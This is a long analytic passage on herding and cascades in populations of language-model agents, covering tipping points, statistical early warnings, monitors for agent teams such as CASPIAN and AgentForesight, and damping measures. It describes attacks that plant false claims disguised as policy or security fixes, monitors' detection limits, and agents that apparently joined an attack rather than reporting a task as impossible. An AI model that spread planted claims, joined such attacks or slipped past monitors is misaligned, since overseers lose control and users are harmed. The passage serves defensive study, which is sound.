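An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post followed with a probability of at most 1 percent. One that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it followed with a probability of 20 to 94 percent, depending on the post. The share is the same, so the model must also respond to the number. But it doesn't respond to the number alone either:

| Contacts | 20 | 50 | 152 |
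|---|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts at which following becomes more likely than not | 28–34% | 18–29% | 8–12% |
| The same as a number of contacts | 6–7 | 9–15 | 12–18 |

Agents with more contacts need more of them to share a post before sharing it themselves, but those sharers make up a smaller fraction of their contacts. This agrees with the scripted-peer experiments, in which both the number and the fraction mattered. The pattern is hard to defend as careful inference. If not sharing a post meant rejecting it, 20 of 100 contacts sharing it would be stronger evidence against the post than 2 of 10. Perhaps the model reacts to 20 as a large number, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

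Baumann and Starnini define the tipping point as the proportion of first sharers at which the cascade reaches half of the population. They calculated it for two random networks and for a network with hubs, in which most agents have three to five contacts but a few have many more:

| Post | Random, 2 contacts on average | Random, 5 on average | Hubs, about 6 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
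| "Migration must be stopped." | not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The simulations with a language model behind every agent followed these predictions closely, although the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted.

The post about guns sets off a cascade on the sparsest network more easily than the other posts because agents often share it after only one contact has. Agents with three contacts, one of which had shared, passed it on 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 23 percent for the other posts. Watts's condition gives a reproduction number of 0.79 for this post on the sparse network and at most 0.33 for the others. Although 0.79 is below 1, each first sharer still leads several others to share, and the cascade then continues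 through agents that see two sharers.

An operator who measured only one response curve would have made a badly wrong forecast. When the researchers averaged the curves over all numbers of contacts, they forecast a tipping point of 1 percent or less for the hub network, instead of 4 to 13 percent. Agents with ten or more contacts made up 11 percent of that network but 94 percent of the weight in the average, and they need the smallest share of their contacts to have shared a post before they share it too. Applying the curve for 155 contacts to every agent was usually worse. The forecast was that first sharers making up 0.5 percent of agents would tip every network if the curve was read as a response to the share of contacts who had shared, and that no post would spread much if it was read as a response to their number.

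The match between forecast and simulation is limited evidence, because the simulated agents received exactly the same prompt as in the measurement. It confirms the cascade theory and shows that the measurement should include the number of contacts. It doesn't show that a deployed agent, which has a memory, its own task and the text of what others wrote, would behave as it did in the test. The results also come from one small model, one prompt and four political posts, and from networks in which an agent's contacts rarely follow each other. Errors in the curve matter most near the tipping point, where an operator most needs the forecast. Still, the procedure would work for withdrawals as well as posts, provided that the test reproduced the dashboard the agents will see.

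### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Once the agents are running, an operator can watch for statistical signs that a tipping point is near. Many systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach one, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review that covers collapsing fisheries, compares such a system to a ball in a well. As the well flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. The effects of successive disturbances then add up, so measurements of the system vary more, and each one resembles the previous one more closely.

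De Marzo and colleagues' agents, which chose between two meaningless opinions, provide a simple example. Suppose that 1,000 of them all choose again at every step and that neither opinion is ahead. Chance alone moves the lead by about 3 percentage points per step, and each step also multiplies the existing lead by the majority force β. The variance of the lead is the variance of one step's random movement divided by 1 − β², which gives:

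| Majority force β | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What remains of a 10-point lead after five steps | 0.3 points | 3.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Typical size of the random swings | 3.7 points | 5.3 points | 10.1 points |
| Correlation between one step and the next | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The average lead stays at zero until β passes its critical value of 1, but an operator who saw the swings grow from 4 points to 10 would have good reason to worry.

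*Human Values Matter* (2026) applied this idea to simulated communities of language-model agents that held different values. The correlation between successive measurements was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another, which would mean that a disturbance takes about 46 steps to halve in the first and 16 in the second. The paper interprets the higher correlation as a sign that the community is closer to a tipping point. This comparison between communities does not predict when one will collapse, and a slow trend in the data can also raise the correlation.

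The method sometimes fails in the field. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports one such failure in predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies.

A run among agents will probably give little warning. Recovery from small disturbances slows down beforehand only if the system drifts gradually towards its tipping point. If a damning report makes a quarter of all deposit agents withdraw at once, the population jumps past the tipping point without first approaching it. In Granovetter's model of a riot, nobody who joins ever leaves, so there is no recovery to measure, and there is no activity to measure before the first person riots.

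Short runs also leave too little data. With 50 readings, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so an operator who takes one reading a minute needs most of an hour to tell 0.5 from 0.8 with any confidence, but a run like the one in the opening example is over in ten minutes. These statistics are better suited to slow changes, such as a population of agents drifting from one convention to another.

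### Estimating the reproduction number from event times

A more direct approach is to estimate how many further acts each act triggers, using only the times at which they happened. The usual model is the Hawkes process, which seismologists applied early on to earthquakes and their aftershocks. It describes the rate of events at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate of events that nothing in the record triggered. The sum runs over all earlier events, and φ(t − tᵢ) is the amount by which an event at time tᵢ still raises the rate at time t. Adding up φ over all later times gives the branching ratio n, or reproduction number, which is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers.

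Suppose agents make two spontaneous withdrawals a minute and each withdrawal triggers an average of 0.8 more (n = 0.8). The total rate is then 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10 a minute, and 80 percent of these withdrawals are responses to earlier ones. *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data* (2014) explains that n equals the proportion of triggered events only if the background rate, here two a minute, is constant.

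To estimate n, an analyst assumes a shape for φ, such as an exponential decay, and has a computer search for the values of μ, n and the speed of decay that make the observed event times most probable. With good values, the predicted rate is high when events occurred and low between them.

Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, offer a shortcut that needs no assumption about the shape of φ. One counts the events in many equal time windows and calculates

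n ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of the counts)

If agents withdraw independently at a constant rate and average 50 withdrawals per window, the variance is also about 50 and n is zero. If the average is the same but the variance is 1,250, n is 0.8.

With the shortcut, it is also easy to mistake a common cause for copying. Suppose the agents never see each other, but news arrives in bursts, so the expected number of withdrawals per window switches at random between 20 and 80. The mean is still 50, but the variance is 950, and the formula gives an n of 0.77 even though no agent copied another.

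### The dispute over markets

Economists and physicists have argued about this problem for years. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the process to price changes in S&P 500 futures, the contracts at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. Using windows of 10 to 30 minutes, they found that n rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007, and attributed the increase to algorithmic trading.

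Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found that n had stayed close to 1 since 1998. They used two-month windows and modelled an event's influence as fading much more slowly than exponentially. They also applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to artificial data in which n was fixed at 1 and reactions sped up over the years, as they had in the real market. The estimates came out below 1 and rose steadily. In the slower market of 1998, the method missed much of an event's influence because it arrived after the 30-minute window had closed.

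Filimonov and Sornette had warned that short windows probably made their estimates too low. Long windows make them too high, because the background rate changes within them. Their model failed a statistical test in 0.1 percent of 10-minute windows, 13 percent of 30-minute windows and more than half of one-hour windows. In a reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013), they argued that the daily rhythm of trading is very hard to remove and greatly distorts n. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for that rhythm. *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that the later method, which assumes no shape, again gave a stable value close to 1.

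Both sides agree that fast reactions became more common but disagree about the level of n. An operator of AI agents therefore has reason to doubt that an estimate of 0.8 is safely below 1. A sudden rise in n, measured the same way every time, is more informative.

The flash crash seems to be an example of such a rise. According to Filimonov and Sornette, n climbed from its usual 0.72 to 0.95 at the height of the crash, but stayed normal on 27 April 2010, when prices fell by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greece's debt. At 14:30 on the day of the crash, two minutes before the large selling program started, n was already higher than 95 percent of readings. That was a weak warning, because one reading in 20 is that high by definition. With a new reading every five minutes, this happens about four times on an average trading day, nearly always without a crash.

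Even a correct n would not measure herding among traders. One trader who splits a large order into ten parts produces a burst that looks like nine responses to the first sale. Operators of AI agents can avoid this error by counting only each agent's first withdrawal, because their logs record which agent acted.

### Telling copying from similarity

Finance researchers have a simpler measure of herding, which Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny introduced in 1992 in a study of 769 US pension funds. For each share and quarter, it starts from b, the proportion of the funds trading that share that bought it, and subtracts b̄, the proportion of buyers across all shares:

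H = |b − b̄| − (average of |b − b̄| if the funds had traded independently)

The second term is necessary because a few independent traders will often lean to one side by chance. If ten funds trade a share, eight of them buy, and b̄ is one half, the first term is 30 percentage points. Ten coin tosses differ from an even split by 12 points on average, so H is 18 points. The average H for the pension funds was only 2.7 points.

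The herding measure H captures any joint movement, whether or not the agents copy one another. Subtracting b̄ removes the effect of a general wave of buying, but not of a shared reaction to news about one company. Song's trading agents could not see one another, but their H would presumably have risen as their documents overlapped more.

More detailed records do not remove the problem. Manski (1993) called it the reflection problem, by analogy with an observer trying to work out whether a person's mirror image causes her movements or reflects them. A group's average behaviour is made up of its members' behaviour, so the two may be linked because the group influences its members, because the members have similar characteristics, or because they face the same circumstances. In the standard linear model, data on behaviour alone cannot separate these explanations.

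Shalizi and Thomas (2011) showed that knowing who is connected to whom doesn't solve this either. Similar individuals tend to form links. If the trait that brought them together also affects how they act, and the data omit it, one individual's act will predict a contact's later act even if neither influenced the other. The July message board is an example, since it mostly attracted agents that were already stuck. Knowing who acted first doesn't help, because the same trait can lead one agent to act sooner than another.

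Hiding the social signal from a random subset of agents would distinguish copying from similar reactions to the same news. Suppose that 500 of the thousand deposit agents, chosen at random, see the number of withdrawals and the other 500 do not. Bad news arrives, and 400 agents in the first group withdraw but only 300 in the second. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in model, instructions and news, so about 300 withdrawals in each group would have happened without copying, and seeing the count caused the extra 100 in the first group.

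This comparison has two weaknesses. If the agents without the count can notice the run in some other way, such as through the price of the bank's shares, the difference between the groups understates the count's effect. Hiding the count also shrinks the run, because half of the population can't copy. To learn what would happen if every agent saw the count, an operator would need several separate populations, each with a different proportion of agents that can't see it, like the separate worlds of the song experiment.

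Customers whose agents are left uninformed during a bank run may also object. A less objectionable design shows every agent the true choices of ten randomly selected peers. When 20 percent of the population has left, 38 percent of agents will see at most one departure among their ten, and 12 percent will see four or more. Chance alone determines which agents see more departures, so comparing their behaviour gives a response curve from the live system without deceiving anyone.

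### Monitors for teams of agents

Researchers have also built software that watches agents as they work. Two such monitors appeared in May 2026, one for attacks that spread between agents and one for mistakes that ruin a task.

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tracks influence between agents. After each turn, it estimates how well each agent's activity predicts what another agent does, beyond what the second agent's own past predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and signs such as delays and errors, then combines them in a table of who influences whom. From this table it calculates the strength of the two main patterns of influence. It goes on alert when total influence and the strongest pattern both grow and the second pattern catches up with the strongest, a sign that separate streams of influence are merging.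 It confirms a cascade at once only if there is also an unbroken path of strong links and either an abrupt change or a spread across several channels. Otherwise it waits a few turns to see whether the pattern lasts.

The test ran 727 scenarios from two collections of attacks on agent teams, 169 of them harmless, in each of four agent frameworks, for a total of 2,908 runs. The monitor detected 79 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and its live alerts caught 74 percent within five turns of the attack. Venkatesh and colleagues report the delay for three of the frameworks, where the monitor took an average of 1.5 to 2.7 turns to confirm a cascade after it began. Detection fell to 61 percent when the monitor could read only the messages between agents.

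The 79 percent figure comes from a score for the whole run, calculated after it ended, so live alerts may not have a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In a comparison with rival monitors, the software detects 84 percent of attacks in one framework, but its results there for each type of attack range from 72 to 76 percent. An average can't be higher than every number in it, so the size of the software's lead over its rivals is doubtful.

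The second monitor is a small language model that reads the log of a task after every step and either lets the work continue or raises an alarm, naming the faulty step and the agent responsible. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained it to find the "decisive error", the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the failed task succeed. They first showed it pairs of logs that differed only by that step, then rewarded it for naming the right step and agent. They trained and tested it on a total of 2,272 logs of coding, mathematics and research tasks.

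On the 332 logs held back for testing, the specialised monitor raised a false alarm in 4 of 169 successful runs, or 2.4 percent, and identified the exact faulty step in 59.5 percent of failed runs. With only four false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, identified the faulty step in 54 percent of failed runs but raised false alarms in 43 percent of successful ones. When the specialised monitor detected a failure, the step it identified was on average 0.59 steps from the true one. This distance doesn't measure delay, because a monitor that raised the alarm at step 9 and correctly identified step 6 as faulty would score zero.

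Neither test included herding. Zhang and colleagues' monitor looks for a mistake within one task, but a run on a sound bank may involve no mistakes, since each withdrawal can be sensible on its own.

The influence monitor is closer to what an operator needs, since copying should also make one agent's acts predict another's. But a common cause can have the same effect. If two agents react to the same news and one is always faster, the faster agent's withdrawals will predict the slower one's. The monitor adjusts for each agent's own past, but that doesn't remove this effect, because the news is new to both. Venkatesh and colleagues also tested small teams. In the worst case, part of the calculation takes eight times as long whenever the number of agents doubles, which would be a serious obstacle with 1,200 agents on a message board.

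Before the attack, runs in which it later succeeded looked almost the same as runs in which it failed. The monitor can therefore detect influence as it spreads, but it can't identify vulnerable teams in advance.

### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks made up 77 percent of the runs in the CASPIAN test. With a detection rate of 79 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, 98 percent of alarms would be real in such a mixture. In ordinary use, cascades should be far rarer. Suppose that an operator runs 10,000 teams of agents a day and that one of them has a cascade:

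| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real cascades detected per day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.79 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.79 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.79 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.79 | 44% |

The table's figures are optimistic, because a monitor made less sensitive to avoid false alarms usually misses more real cascades too. Staff who receive more than 600 false alarms for every real one, as in the first row, will soon stop checking the alarms.

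Requiring two monitors to agree helps if their errors are independent. Two monitors with the rates in the first row would give 25 false alarms a day instead of 500, but would detect 62 percent of cascades instead of 79. As with a quorum of startled fish, most of the reduction in false alarms disappears if the same harmless event, such as a busy hour or a software update, sets off both.

For half of all alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 12,700. If a monitor raises no alarms in N harmless runs, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. Demonstrating a rate of 1 in 12,700 would therefore take about 38,000 harmless runs without a false alarm, whereas the CASPIAN test contained 676 harmless runs.

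## Damping a cascade

A monitor can report a cascade, but slowing one requires changing the agents or their surroundings. Because a run may last only minutes, most of these changes must be in place before the agents start work. An operator can change what agents see, how strongly they respond, which agents can see each other, which agents take part, how fast they can act and what they gain by leaving.

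### A model of how an error spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, offer a model that covers several of these changes at once. It follows one false claim through a team of agents that read each other's messages. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)] · {1 − Π [1 − β · sⱼ(t)]}

where the product Π runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The number β is the chance that a message from an agent relying on the claim wins over a reader, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The first part of the formula covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it. The second covers agents that don't yet rely on it, each of which takes it up if at least one message persuades it.

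While few agents rely on the claim, it tends to spread if

βρ(A)/δ > 1

Here A is a table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. If every agent reads the same number of others, ρ(A) equals that number. The ratio βρ(A)/δ works like a reproduction number, because an agent convinces about βρ(A) others per round and keeps the claim for 1/δ rounds on average.

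Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds. For teams in which every agent reads every other, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In a team of six such agents, ρ(A) is 5 and the ratio is 0.37 × 5/0.025, or 74. By the formula, a claim that starts with one of the six will have reached an average of 47 percent of the team after one round, 80 percent after two and 95 percent after three.

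| Change to the team of six | β | ρ(A) | δ | βρ(A)/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 5 | 0.025 | 74 |
| Each agent reads two others | 0.37 | 2 | 0.025 | 30 |
| A filter on messages | 0.05 | 5 | 0.025 | 10 |
| Frequent correction | 0.37 | 5 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Filter and fewer links | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 | 4 |
| Fewer links and frequent correction | 0.37 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Filter and frequent correction | 0.05 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
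| Filter, fewer links and milder correction | 0.05 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Xie and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 in a fully linked team with their filter switched on, but the values for correction are only illustrative. No single change in the table is enough. If only β changed, it would have to fall below 0.005. Raising δ alone can't work, because the ratio would still be 1.85 even if agents dropped the claim every round.

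The criterion can also miss a cascade. In a chain where each agent reads only the one before it, nothing feeds back, so ρ(A) is 0 and the ratio predicts no growth. Yet a codeword planted in such a chain reached 92 percent of the agents, because each agent passed it to the next. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

### Changing what agents see

The filter checks each message before other agents read it. It splits the message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass. The filter returns claims that contradict the record to the sender with the evidence, and removes them if repeated rewrites fail. It treats all other claims as uncertain. The fastest mode forwards these with a warning label, a middle mode checks those from influential agents against outside evidence,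 and a strict mode checks them all.

Xie and colleagues tested the filter on three kinds of agent team by planting one false claim, which in some runs was worded as company policy or an urgent security fix. On average, the final result was free of the error in 89 percent of runs in the fastest mode, 93 percent in the middle mode and 94 percent in the strict mode. In a separate comparison, about 2 percent of unprotected runs ended without the error. The fastest mode's rate fell to 58 percent for one combination of team and attack, but the strict mode processed 2.7 times as much text per usable result. Detecting false claims without blocking them helped little, as only 3 percent of those runs ended without the error.

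The filter seems to have slowed the error without pushing it below the threshold. In one fully linked team, the fitted values still implied that an error would grow by about 15 percent per round, enough to double its reach in five rounds, so longer tasks might give worse results. The filter also checks only whether claims are true. In a bank run, it would let through an accurate message such as "400 customers have withdrawn."

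Hiding the count deals with that case more directly. In the song experiment, populations that saw no counts produced almost the same ranking each time. Hashemi and colleagues found that when counts were visible, sorting songs by popularity increased divergence from independent choices in 12 of 13 models, so an operator who must publish counts can at least shuffle the options.

Hiding counts achieves little if agents can see others' choices in another way. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) simulated a social network whose users were language models. When social statistics were hidden, reposts still showed users what others had chosen. The network's structure barely changed, and users followed and reposted slightly more.

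An operator could instead hide choices only at the start, as Banerjee suggested for people. In the earlier queue example, where each member's signal is right 70 percent of the time, the wrong cascade forms about 25 percent of the time. If the first 31 members choose without seeing one another and the operator then publishes their choices, the majority is wrong only about 1 percent of the time. Each of the 31 does slightly worse than they could have by following others. As with any pooling of signals, this works only if the signals' errors are independent.

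Collecting independent answers first also takes time. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes a group of models solving school mathematics problems. The fastest answered in 1.3 seconds, but the others had to wait 15.2 seconds for the slowest.

Delaying the count is a milder option. In the first section's example, each of a thousand deposit agents looks up one random account per minute and withdraws if that account is empty. With current information, half of the agents withdraw in a little over six minutes. If they see every account as it stood four minutes earlier, that takes between 17 and 18 minutes. The delay gives the bank or a regulator about 11 more minutes to respond, but if nobody does, the run still empties the bank.

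### Making agents harder to sway

The simplest way to change how agents respond is to tell them to trust their own judgement. Hussain and Nielbo, in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured what such instructions cost. They define resistance as the share of its right answers that a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is the share of its wrong answers that a model corrects when its peers all give the right one. Five of their six methods changed the averages for 23 models on the exam-style test MMLU as follows, in percentage points:

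| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to double-check its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Tell it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Describe it as an independent thinker | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Add a dissenting peer with a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Have it reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Instructions that made models more resistant to wrong peers also made them more resistant to right ones. Hussain and Nielbo explain that the model can't distinguish a confident wrong peer from a confident right one, so an instruction can make it defer to peers more or less, but can't make it defer only to those who are right. They designed the second method in the table to avoid this problem, but it showed the same trade-off as the others.

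Reasoning can do better because it gives the model evidence that doesn't come from its peers. On subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference on subjects that depend on recall, and on a set of hard science questions it raised resistance by 4.7 points but lowered receptivity by 10.0. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the subjects after seeing the results, although a second person who knew only the sorting rule agreed on 56 of the 57.

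Making an agent more stubborn helps only if its peers are wrong often enough. Double-checking reduces an agent's willingness to accept correct views from peers about twice as much as it increases its resistance to mistaken ones. If giving in to mistaken peers and rejecting correct ones are equally harmful, double-checking helps only when agents that are right face mistaken peers at least twice as often as agents that are wrong face correct ones. If keeping money in a failing bank is ten times as harmful as leaving a sound one, the first situation must be about 19 times as common as the second.

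A deposit agent would probably gain more from access to the bank's accounts than from an instruction to stand firm. Hussain and Nielbo expect such outside checks to improve both measures but did not test this.

Two other adjustments have weak support. Operators could make the models' output less random, but in the song experiment this did not reduce overall divergence or unpredictability among the models that answer directly. They could also require a quorum before a group acts. In a test reported in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), groups that needed a two-thirds vote to accept a leader's answer scored 64 for accuracy, compared with 50 for groups that needed a simple majority. But the test assumed that the leader always proposed a poor answer that could barely win the vote, which built in an advantage for the stricter rule. A quorum also delays the response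 to real danger, as it does in fish schools, and doesn't help if many agents make the same mistake at once.

### Cutting links and limiting hubs

Wang and Saxena give a simple rule for how far a harmful message spreads:

R = k · p

where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the probability that a reader both follows it and passes it on. If p is 0.1, the message dies out on average as long as fewer than ten agents read it. A model that is ten times as resistant gains nothing if ten times as many agents read each message. They therefore recommend limiting how many agents one message can reach, in addition to making agents more cautious.

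Tests with language models complicate this advice. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether 448 real-world claims were true. Each agent had between two and six neighbours. After every round, software combined each agent's judgement with its neighbours':

score = [αpᵢyᵢ + (1 − α)Σpⱼyⱼ] / [αpᵢ + (1 − α)Σpⱼ]

Here y is 0 if an agent judges the claim true and 1 if false, p is the agent's stated confidence, and α sets how much weight an agent gives itself. The agent's new judgement is "false" if the score is at least one half.

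If α is 0.75 and all agents are equally confident, an agent with two neighbours keeps its judgement even if both disagree, while an agent with six gives it up once five disagree. Having fewer links therefore protects mistaken judgements from the crowd as well as correct ones, which may be why denser groups did better on average. At that α, GPT-4o groups with six neighbours per agent reached the right verdict 85 percent of the time and agreed in 3.4 rounds, compared with 79 percent and 5.1 rounds for groups with two. The standard errors were up to 9 points, so the gain in accuracy could be due to chance. Dense groups also agreed more often on a wrong verdict with high confidence, especially when agents gave their own judgement little weight.

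Removing links can make a cascade more likely. In Watts's model, cutting the average number of neighbours from eight to three raises R from 0.34 to 1.94, because individuals respond to the share of their neighbours that have acted. In the model of Xie and colleagues, removing links always makes a cascade less likely, because each message has its own chance to persuade. Language models respond to both the number and the share of neighbours that have acted, so an operator should measure the response curve before removing links.

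The evidence for protecting hubs is clearer. Xie and colleagues planted errors in two frameworks in which a manager agent coordinates the others. An error planted in the manager reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached only 10 percent of the agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other. A hub can therefore block an error as well as spread it, and an operator with limited capacity for checking should check the hubs first.

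Han and colleagues found that groups with a central agent were more accurate when that agent was a stronger model, and that a weak central agent gained little from strong models around it. The central agent also agreed more often with copies of its own model. Other agents may not correct the central agent's mistakes. In the leader-led discussions described in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), collaborators began by deferring to earlier speakers in about 61 percent of sessions and pushed back in fewer than 1 percent. The paper also describes an arrangement in which agents meet in new small groups each round and see only what their own group writes, which would keep an early error within one group for at least a round.

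### Mixing models and information

Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested using several models as a remedy for agents that are too alike. The teams of agents reviewed computer code, job applications and scientific papers. Over successive rounds, the agents' scores moved closer together and towards the ends of the scale, then changed less and less. In the hiring task, one agent told to favour stereotypical candidates passed its bias on to the others, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. Neither mixing models nor rerunning the team with different random choices noticeably reduced these problems.

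Ganesh and colleagues attribute the failure partly to blind spots that models from different companies share. Their measures can't distinguish agents that copy each other harmfully from agents that learn from each other and rightly reach the same view, but the lasting bias in hiring is hard to explain as learning.

Mixing models may still help when agents decide separately. By the formula for correlated errors, an unlimited number of agents in the prediction market of Begin and colleagues would be equivalent to at most 2.5 independent agents if they ran on different models, compared with 1.5 if they were copies of one. That improvement is too small to justify relying on the agents' agreement. There is better evidence for giving agents different information, as Song's trading agents showed, though some agents will then miss a document that matters.

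Greater variety can also make a cascade easier to start, as a slightly wider spread of thresholds did in Granovetter's crowd. Mixing models that react easily with models that don't may cause the same problem.

### Slowing agents down

Software engineers have long dealt with programs that all contact a service at once. *ContinuityBench* (2026) reports a case in which one AI service failed and 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup. Such a service may accept as few as 15 requests per minute. The rejected programs all retried after exactly two seconds, which kept the backup overloaded. Adding a random delay to each retry spread the requests out and let the backup recover.

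Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HiveMind*, combined several such measures after three of eleven coding agents crashed while sharing one connection to a language model. Their software limits simultaneous requests and retries failed ones after increasing, partly random delays. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, it blocks all traffic for ten seconds and then tries a single request. In tests with 10 to 50 agents, these measures cut the failure rate from 72–100 percent to 0–18 percent. Limiting simultaneous requests alone still left 82 percent of agents failing in one test, so the retries were essential.

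The agents in these tests were mock programs and the service was simulated. The results are good evidence about congestion, which has the same effect whether or not the agents are intelligent, but they provide little evidence about copying. A random delay of a few seconds won't stop a depositor from following others, though it may leave time for a correction to arrive. Wang and Saxena's simulated market gives more direct support for slowing decisions, since a crash there was about half as deep when agents decided every four minutes instead of every minute.

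Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. During the flash crash of 2010, the futures exchange paused trading in the S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

China's experience in January 2016 was very different. Under a new rule, a 5 percent fall in the main share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell 5 percent, then reached 7 percent about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached 7 percent only about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

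Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their sales bring the closure nearer. Economists call this a magnet effect. The speed of the second falls fits that explanation, but investors also had bad news about the economy and the currency at the time, so the halts may not have caused all of the rush. The two thresholds were also unusually close together, so a small further fall after the first pause was enough to trigger the second halt.

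*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes similar circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. They would begin with higher transaction costs or speed limits for particular agents and end, if necessary, with a pause on all non-essential activity. The proposal is untested. Agents that can read the rule and act within seconds might rush to trade before a pause even faster than people do. Gradual limits should cause less of a rush than a sudden closure because an agent that waits slightly too long loses less.

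### Removing the reward for leaving first

All of the measures so far leave the motive for a bank run in place. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 depositors, if 50 people withdraw, they get $100 each, while those who wait get only $85. If an insurer guarantees every depositor at least $100, waiting is never worse than withdrawing, however many others withdraw, and it pays $110 if most people stay. Diamond and Dybvig showed that a credible guarantee can prevent the run, in which case the insurer pays nothing.

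The guarantee must cover the people who might run. At Silicon Valley Bank, most deposits were uninsured. Three days after the run, the US authorities promised to protect all of them, but the bank had already closed. Insurance also gives depositors less reason to notice that a bank is badly managed, since they no longer lose anything if it fails. Governments therefore combine insurance with supervision and usually limit the amount covered.

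A platform for AI agents could remove the advantage of withdrawing first without insuring anyone. It could collect all withdrawal requests over an hour and pay each the same share of the available money. Agents would still have reason to leave a weak bank, but they would gain nothing by asking earlier in the hour.

The same idea may apply to tasks. If the agents in the July attack could have earned credit for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, they would have had less to gain by joining the attack. This remedy is an analogy from banking and has not been tested. Agents might learn to call hard tasks impossible, so someone would have to check their reports.

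### The cost of stopping correct alarms

Few of these measures can distinguish a false alarm from a real one. Suppose that one run in ten has a real cause, and that a measure stops 80 percent of all runs. Out of 100 runs, it stops 72 needless ones but also keeps agents in a failing bank eight times. It is worthwhile only if each failure to leave does less than nine times as much harm as a needless run. A weaker measure has the same threshold, because it stops proportionally fewer runs of both kinds.

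Channels that carry alarms also carry corrections. On the July message board, a warning about one risky experiment made other agents more cautious. A limit on how many agents could read each post would have slowed that warning as well as the call to attack. An operator might exempt messages that contain checkable evidence from the limit, but attackers would then have a reason to fake such messages, as they faked security notices in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

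Selective measures are therefore better where they exist. Tools that let an agent check the facts should make it leave a failing bank sooner and a sound one less often. Blunt measures such as pauses make more sense for actions that are hard to undo, where a short delay does little harm compared with a mistake, but less sense for agents that defend a computer network, since an attacker can use the pause.

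### Who can act when agents have different owners

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no common authority. The controls become harder for any one organisation to apply from the first situation to the third.

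| Measure | Strongest relevant test | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding counts | Populations of language models | Whoever publishes the counts |
| Filtering messages | Small teams of language models | Whoever carries the messages |
| Reasoning before answering | Single models with scripted peers | Each owner, for its own agents |
| Changing links | Groups of seven language models | Whoever runs the shared platform |
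| Mixing models | Small teams of language models | One owner within a team, but nobody across the whole market |
| Random delays and request limits | Mock agents on a simulated service | The service the agents use |
| Trading halts | Markets of people and conventional algorithms | An exchange or regulator |
| Guarantees | Banks with human depositors | A government or a well-funded platform |

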